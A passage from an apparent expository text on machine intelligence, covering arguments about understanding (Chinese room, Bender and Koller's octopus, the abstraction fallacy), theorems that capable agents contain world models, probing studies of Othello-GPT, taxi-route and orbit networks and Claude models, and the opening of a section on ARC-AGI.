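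In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering the questions. Searle imagined the man working a huge network of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. Opening the right valves produces the right answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the signals without the brain's power to cause mental states. But showing that no single part of the plumbing understands Chinese proves little, since no single neuron does either.

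Chalmers later asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job. The person would behave as before and never report a change. He thought it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the person also behaves as before but notices their experience shrinking, and cannot say so because they no longer control their body.

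### The octopus

In 2020, the language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a related argument about systems that learn only from text. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

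Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers want to communicate, which is usually about something other than words. They conclude that a system given only words cannot learn this relation and so cannot understand language. They also predict that such a system will fail in new situations.

The prediction now looks wrong, since current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can reply that the models, unlike the octopus, were trained on many texts about bears. That is true, but it also shows how much people have written down about the world. Some gaps remain. In a discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter wrote that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often act on reasons they leave out of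 their written decisions. Another commenter described pictures in which models drew a possum well but labeled its foot "ear". A computer-vision engineer answered that this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had added vision to language models as an afterthought.

The claim about understanding also depends on what it takes for a word to refer to something. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. If a language community can connect Putnam's word to elms, it might do the same for the words of a machine that learns from its texts. The octopus would still lack what people learn by handling sticks. But Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to learning from text alone and allowed that other kinds of data could supply meaning. Many current models also learn from images and sound,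 so the argument in its original form doesn't apply to them.

### Computation as a description

Alexander Lerchner revived Searle's line of thought in 2026 under the name "abstraction fallacy". Bishop and Nasuto explain the fallacy as mistaking a computational description of a physical process for the process itself. A computer has voltages, and people decide which symbols they represent. A computation is therefore a description that people have made, and like a map of a river, it doesn't contain the thing it describes.

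Suppose an electronic circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If engineers read high as 1 and low as 0, the circuit computes "and", since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they read high as 0 and low as 1, the same circuit computes "or", since the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is correct. Lerchner concludes that computation cannot produce consciousness, because what a system computes depends on how an observer reads it and whether it is conscious does not. He also rejects the robot reply, because sensors turn light and pressure into numbers and motors turn the program's results into movement, so the program itself still handles only symbols.

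The usual answer is that relabelling the voltages doesn't change their causes and effects, so a functionalist can identify a mental state with that causal pattern, whichever symbols people attach to it. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system begins and ends. But biologists make the same sort of choice when they decide where a heart ends and an artery begins, and the heart pumps blood whatever they decide. If such choices show that a computer's organisation can't produce a mind, it's unclear why they don't show the same about a brain's. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that a living body maintains itself through its metabolism, so its states matter to it without any observer. That is a hypothesis about what consciousness needs, and it isn't established by the fact that a computer's states can be described in more than one way.

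### Performance, understanding and consciousness

The arguments differ in what they deny, and so in whether better machines could answer them.

| Argument | What it denies | Could better performance answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace's objection | That machines can originate anything | Yes |
| Look-up table | That good answers guarantee intelligence | No, it assumes perfect answers |
| Chinese room | That running a program is enough for understanding | No, it assumes perfect answers |
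| Octopus | That text alone can teach meaning, or prepare a system for new situations | Only the part about new situations |
| Abstraction fallacy | That computation can produce consciousness | No |

Only Lovelace's objection and the octopus's failure with the bear are directly relevant to whether machines can do all human cognitive work. A room that answered like a native speaker could do a translator's job, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. If a system without understanding is bound to fail somewhere, then understanding still matters to performance, but tests can reveal the failure. Consciousness matters for a different reason, because people may owe something to a machine that can suffer.

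Not all doubts about consciousness in computers are claims that it is impossible. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish the objection that consciousness depends on something besides computation from the objection that no digital machine could ever be conscious. Searle's argument, as he stated it, is of the first kind. He held that "only a machine could think", since brains are machines, and that any other machine would need the same causal powers as a brain. He left it to science to discover what those powers are. Lerchner similarly allows that engineers could in principle build a non-biological system with the physical conditions for experience.

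## A theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their world

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. He wrote that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at its surroundings whenever it has to act instead of storing a description that may go out of date. He built robots from layers of simple reactions, such as one that kept the robot away from obstacles and another that made it wander. If he was right, engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence without first solving the hard problem of modelling a complicated world.

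Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must contain a model of its world. The agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its surroundings respond to its actions. The proof assumes nothing about what the agent is made of or how it was trained.

### Worlds, goals and agents

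The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent has at least two possible actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can always see which state the world is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with limited error.

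The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room, and then returning to the charger. They also combine into alternatives, where completing any one of several sequences is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to pick the option more likely to work.

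The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best any agent could achieve, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time. The original proof also requires the agent to always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

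### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door with some probability P, and an observer wants to find out P by watching the robot's choices. The proof does this with either-or goals:

1. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then push the door ten times, in which case the door must open at most k times. Or it can turn right and then push ten times, in which case the door must open more than k times.
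2. The robot cannot do both, so its first turn reveals which goal it is pursuing.
3. The observer repeats the offer with k rising from 0 to 10. "More than k" is the better bet at first, and "at most k" is the better bet at the end.
4. A perfect agent switches as soon as "at most k" becomes the more likely result. If the door opens 70% of the time, it switches at k = 7.
5. A switch at 7 means that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

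An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only where the two options are about equally likely. With δ = 0.1, the robot in this example still has to switch at 7, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

This completes a set of three related problems. A planner uses a model and a goal to work out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and an agent's behaviour to work out the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues use an agent's behaviour and goal to work out its model of the world.

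The error of the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The opening turn adds one more, so a depth of 11 allows five pushes and a depth of 101 allows fifty. With δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| True probability P | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|
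| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The error in the bottom row is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to P. At depth 101, the recovered model might show an event with a probability of 1% as impossible or as two and a half times as likely as it is. The formula guarantees an estimate within a tenth of the true value only at a depth of about 220 when P is 0.5, and about 22,000 when P is 0.01. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events, including ones that would matter greatly to people.

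Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the agent needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet at depth 901 the formula again gives an error of at most 0.07 for P = 0.5.

### Agents that need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no model. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either one is the best choice whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from the agent's choice. No procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always chooses perfectly.

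This exposes a weakness in an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must follow a fixed rule. That rule could be to take the same action in every state, which would not model the system. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) observes that such constant rules can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps.

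An agent built for one purpose may also need less of a world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies agents that are optimal for a single reward and notes that their behaviour does not contain full information about their surroundings. Brooks could therefore be right about a robot that only has to avoid furniture, but in the worlds the theorem covers, his claim fails for an agent that must handle many different goals over many steps.

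### An experiment with imperfect agents

Real agents often succeed at most goals and fail completely at a few. A single complete failure makes δ equal to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether their method still works in this case. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the average error.

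| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from the more experienced agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* supports this result with a theorem that requires good performance only on average.

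The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents had explicit models. Each one estimated the probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The recovery method used only their choices, but those choices were based on the models. The errors in the last row also stop falling at about the level expected from the errors in the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent already uses, but it does not test whether an agent built without one develops it.

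### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make some choices at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, so its choices would reveal nothing.

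Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between making the door open several times in a row and making it stay shut several times in a row. Suppose a perfect agent chooses three openings in a row over the door staying shut once, but chooses the door staying shut once over four openings in a row. The first choice means that P³ is at least 1 − P, and the second that P⁴ is at most 1 − P. Those two choices alone place P between about 0.68 and 0.72.

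A further extension covers worlds where the agent cannot see which state it is in. The result holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. A robot in a building of identical rooms can wander and act at random until it has pushed the right door ten times, without knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it bets on how often the door will open. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, it might not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes suspects that a time penalty could also make the result false. People usually want a task done by a deadline and want to know when it is finished, so this extension has little bearing on most practical work.

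The theorem also assumes that someone tells the agent its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption and examines what an agent must remember if it has to infer the task from its own experience.

### Accurate in places

The theorem's standard becomes harder to meet as goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for imperfect agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. Whatever limit below 1 is set on the failure rate, such an agent reaches or exceeds it at some goal depth. Small shortfalls compound over a long task, as small errors do in a long chain of predictions. Competence at ever deeper goals would reveal an ever more accurate model, but these agents cannot stay competent as goals deepen.

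Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only at goals whose success depends on one particular transition, meaning one result of one action in one state. If an agent does well at those goals, its choices reveal an accurate estimate for that transition, however accurate its estimates for other transitions are. In their small test world, this reduced the upper bound on the error at depth 100 from the original 5.31% to 0.67%.

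They also tested agents in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door where the agent's model had passed their check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often went round in loops. A practical drawback is that whoever runs the check must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, a false model of the world can explain its behaviour, so where the model has not passed the check, behaviour alone cannot show what the agent knows.

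### What "contain" means

A look-up table could satisfy the theorem. Suppose a programmer who knows the door's probability writes down the robot's first turn for each value of k, "right" for 0 to 6 and "left" for 7 to 10. The table contains that probability in the theorem's sense, because an observer can recover it from the entries. But the robot only reads off a turn and never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model exists in the agent's behaviour does not show that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that a companion theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. To find out, researchers have to look inside the system, as they have done with Othello-GPT.

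The theorem still has consequences for arguments about what machines lack. It implies that a machine with no information about how its world works will fail at varied goals with many steps, at least in worlds of this kind. If a machine succeeds, the information must have come from its training, its designers or its own experience.

A recovered model may also be much poorer than a person's, because it contains the probability of each next state but no explanation of it. Suppose a lamp and a fan in a house always come on together. A robot can't tell from the probabilities whether the lamp's circuit drives the fan or the fan's circuit drives the lamp, and it can achieve its goals in that house without knowing. If someone rewired the house, however, the robot would need to know which circuit drove the other. Richens and Everitt's companion theorem, published in 2024, shows that an agent able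 to adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

These theorems describe what a general agent would contain. They don't show that anyone can build one, and they leave open whether learning one is intractable, as van Rooij and colleagues claim. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world, and that where nobody can learn such a model, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that nobody can adequately model complex systems, could use this as an argument against AGI. But Richens and colleagues apply the limit to natural agents as well as artificial ones, so it would also apply to people.

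## Othello-GPT: looking for internal models inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a system to test whether it uses an internal model. This is easiest when they know exactly what model to look for, as in a board game, where the only thing to model is the position on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of up to 60 squares, without recording colours or captures, and trained the model to predict the next square. The model started with random weights and was not given the rules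 or told that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

One version of the network learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% before any training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data and trained it again. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

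### Reading the board with a probe

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT holds 512 numbers, which make up its internal activity. Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to read from these numbers whether each square is empty, black or white. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activity must contain that information in some form.

A probe might also compute the board from traces of the moves in the network's activity. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a network with random weights, which passes on some information about the moves but has learned nothing. The table shows the share of squares the probes got wrong at each network's best layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

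| Probe | Random weights | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The nonlinear probe had the same capacity in every column, so its much lower error on the trained networks must come from something those networks learned.

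### Editing the board

The probes don't show that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the board inside the network:

1. They gave the network the beginning of a game and stopped the calculation at a middle layer.
2. They chose one square, such as E6, and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. They adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read the new state. The method is the same backward calculation that trains a network, but it changes the activity and leaves the weights alone.
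4. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old disc from earlier information.
5. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorised moves for them from its training games. For these boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

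This is strong evidence for the weakest kind of internal model, a map of the present state. It also supports part of the second kind, a rule for how actions change the state, because the inner board has to change correctly after each move. Othello can't test for the strongest kind, which can be used to answer "what if" questions about past events, because the moves determine the whole board and leave no hidden conditions to infer.

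The linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to read whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for black and white. Suppose an internal number is +1 when a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On black's turn, +1 means a black disc, and on white's turn it means a white one. A linear probe can't reverse the meaning of a number every turn, so it can't read colours from it.

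This result makes it much less likely that the probe is computing the board itself, since a linear probe is too simple to do much calculation. Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

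### A bag of heuristics

Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simple shortcuts may be enough to find them. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcuts.

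A rival view is that networks like this consist mostly of shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses from 2024, one of a network trained on Othello and one of language models doing arithmetic. Both found "bags of heuristics", collections of local rules of thumb, where others had hoped to find a coherent model. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played A4 and has a disc on C4, any disc on B4 is now the opponent's too.

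Enough rules like this would give the right board nearly all the time, so people on both sides can accept that the network contains a map. They disagree about how the network produces the map, and therefore about what it will do in situations unlike its training.

Vafa and colleagues got mixed results when they trained Othello networks further on new tasks. A network trained to draw the whole board often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had recovered only as much of the board as its original task required. In another test, they gave boards arbitrary labels and checked whether a network treated two games alike if they led to the same board. A network of the same type as Othello-GPT did no better than one without Othello training. But Othello training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% when the task was to identify which colour had more discs, so what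 it had learned was useful for more than predicting moves.

### The taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes. A second learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which mimicked traffic, and a third learned from random walks through the city.

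All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly every direction they gave followed a real street, and 96 to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes identified the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to show why checking one step at a time can be misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore checked longer sequences of directions. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same final destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that reach different corners should allow different ones.

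They also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of their directions with random legal turns and always leaving a way to the destination.

| Training routes | Score for treating the same place alike | Score for telling places apart | Valid routes, detour at 1% of steps | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
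| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A perfect map would score 1 in the first two columns. Some of the low scores for telling places apart are expected, because a network trained on shortest routes learns to give legal but pointless turns almost no probability. The detour failures are harder to excuse, because a single wrong turn can leave these networks unable to give a valid route.

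Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a street map from the third network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone can't explain the result. But this was the network that handled detours almost perfectly, so an incoherent map doesn't always lead to failure.

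The third network was also larger than the first and had about thirty times as many training routes. But the second network did no better than the first, despite having ten times as many routes and being as large as the third. This suggests that the kind of route mattered more than the amount of data. Shortest routes never show how to recover from a wrong turn, while random walks show all sorts of movements. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

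A network's shape also affects its performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones, keeping the number of weights about the same. Extra depth improved performance substantially, while extra width hardly helped. Working out a position after dozens of turns takes many successive steps, and each layer allows only a limited number. The study also changed the test to stop requiring longer plans than the training routes did, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

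The probes are evidence that these networks have the first strength of model, since each network represents its position. The second strength requires a consistent rule for how a turn changes that position, and only the network trained on random walks came close. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. But people also know some routes only by habit, and a commuter may get lost when one familiar road is closed. Vafa and colleagues compared the networks with a perfect map and did not test human drivers, so their results don't show whether the networks or the drivers have the better map.

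### The planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them almost perfectly, but not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the orbits from a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers situations Kepler's ellipses do not. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

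Researchers trained a neural network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. A network that already represented the quantities in Newton's law should have needed few examples to learn this, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

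Next, they used a program to search for the formula that best summarised the network's force predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the program summarised the predictions of a simple learner that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

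The comparison was unfair to the network in one way. A small planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both bodies visibly move and their masses can be worked out from their paths. The result was still wrong, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

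They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the latter numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor, although their training texts included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

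*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to missing inductive biases. The original network received each position as one of thousands of separate tokens, with nothing to show which ones were close together. The paper adds three general biases: nearby positions are similar, motion is continuous, and the next position depends mainly on the last few. With these biases, the network learned a model based on forces, like Newton's, when it was given only a short stretch of the past, and one based on the shape of the orbit, like Kepler's, when it was given a longer stretch. This type of network can therefore learn a force law, but it can also predict accurately without learning one.

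The original orbit network can only forecast what will happen if everything continues as before, which is less than the second strength requires. Nobody could work out from an ellipse alone how a planet would move if its sun suddenly lost half its mass. But Kepler couldn't have predicted this either, and almost seventy years passed between his last law of planetary motion and Newton's *Principia*. A network's failure to discover Newton's law from orbits therefore isn't evidence that it is below human level.

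### Internal models in large language models

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, which calls the question contested, Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that models that only predict the next token lack world models in principle. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim, because it predicts the next token and its predictions depend on an internal representation of the board. LeCun could reply that a 64-square board is far simpler than the world people live in. No one can write down everything a large language model would have to represent about that world, so researchers test for small parts of it.

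In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But different clues can fix the same arrangement. If Ann is in seat 1, putting Ben in seat 2 has the same result as putting Cleo in seat 3, so a model should accept the same further statements after either list of clues. GPT-4, which is also an old model now, scored only 0.21 out of 1 for this kind of consistency.

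*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies the standard set by the Othello work, that a world model must be readable from a network's activity and must affect its predictions. It reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get language models to use such representations, which implies that a model can have the information without using it.

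The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activity for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It relies on the average

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

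where h is the activity in a middle layer and h_final is the activity in the last layer, from which the model calculates its next token. The average covers 1,000 prompts, so that the patterns capture what the activity usually leads the model to produce, whatever the text.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

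Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the pattern for "ant" had simply contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

Another experiment tested whether different calculations use the same piece of information. If a model had a separate rule of thumb for each question about France, changing one shared pattern would not change all the answers. Swapping the pattern for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this method worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly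 for numbers. The results are evidence against the model being only a bag of heuristics, but the many failures mean it may also use heuristics alongside the shared information.

These experiments mainly support the first strength of model, information about how things are arranged. An experiment with rhyme comes closer to supporting the second. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the end of the line changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". Sonnet had chosen the word before the rhyme to suit the rhyme, much as the robot cleaner chooses a turn because of where it leads.

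Some information in the model affected certain tasks but not others. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So it must also hold information about the language in some form that the swap did not change. Similarly, a native speaker can use a grammar rule correctly for a lifetime without being able to state it.

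Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is imperfect and that its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that makes the models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

None of these experiments tests for the third strength of model. When researchers replace a spider with an ant, they make the change themselves, and the model only computes what follows. It doesn't first have to infer a hidden cause, as it would to answer the question about the jammed door. Language models often answer such questions sensibly, but they may be drawing on similar stories in their training texts. Researchers could check by finding the inferred cause inside the model, editing it, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

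## ARC-AGI: a test of learning new tasks, and how machine scores changed

The networks that learned shortest routes through Manhattan gave good directions until a detour took them somewhere unfamiliar. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that systems show their intelligence in unfamiliar situations. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that skill is only the product of intelligence. He published a set of puzzles to measure this efficiency, now called ARC-AGI-1. For five years, language models could solve hardly any of them. Machines have since caught up with people on those puzzles and on a harder second version, and by October 2026 a language model had completed almost all the games in one of the third version's two hidden sets.

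### Why skill is not enough

Chollet objects that developers can get a high score on most AI tests without making a program better at learning new tasks. They can build in knowledge, as the engineers of chess programs did, or add training data. For example, OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took players who were not champions only days to find reliable ways to win.

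In the extreme case, a program stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation it copies the move from the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could play any video game well, but it could handle almost nothing else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it. We can't infer the same about a machine that became good in some other way.

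Chollet's definition therefore compares what a system achieves with what it started from. Schematically, each task adds

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when the practice material gives little away about the test. If two learners start with no relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 100, the first scores ten times as high. In practice nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do.

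Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. They count every environment a program could generate, whereas he thinks intelligence can be compared only over a stated range, and he chooses tasks that matter to humans. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but they are worse at finding the longest route than someone who always goes to the farthest remaining dot. Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit, so his definition allows for machines that learn faster than people.

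In a dialogue about Chollet's definition, the 2024 paper *On a measure of intelligence* describes efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it. Chollet wrote that many definitions may be valid and that he wanted one researchers could use.

### A puzzle in words

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, and a test grid. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to find the rule and draw the output for the test grid.

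In the first example of a simplified version of one of Chollet's puzzles, the input has a red bar at the top and a blue square at the bottom, with four empty rows between them. In the output, the red bar rests on the blue square, which hasn't moved. The rule could be "move red down four rows", "drop red until something stops it" or "move red towards blue until they touch". In the second example, the blue square is to the right of the red bar, with two empty columns between them, and the red bar moves two columns right. Only the third rule fits both examples. In the test grid, the blue square is on the left with five empty columns between them, so the red bar has to move five columns left. The solver must choose the size of the output grid and colour every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

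The puzzles require no language or schooling. Chollet tried to design them so that solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early: an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solutions to old ones shouldn't help.

### Three versions and their human baselines

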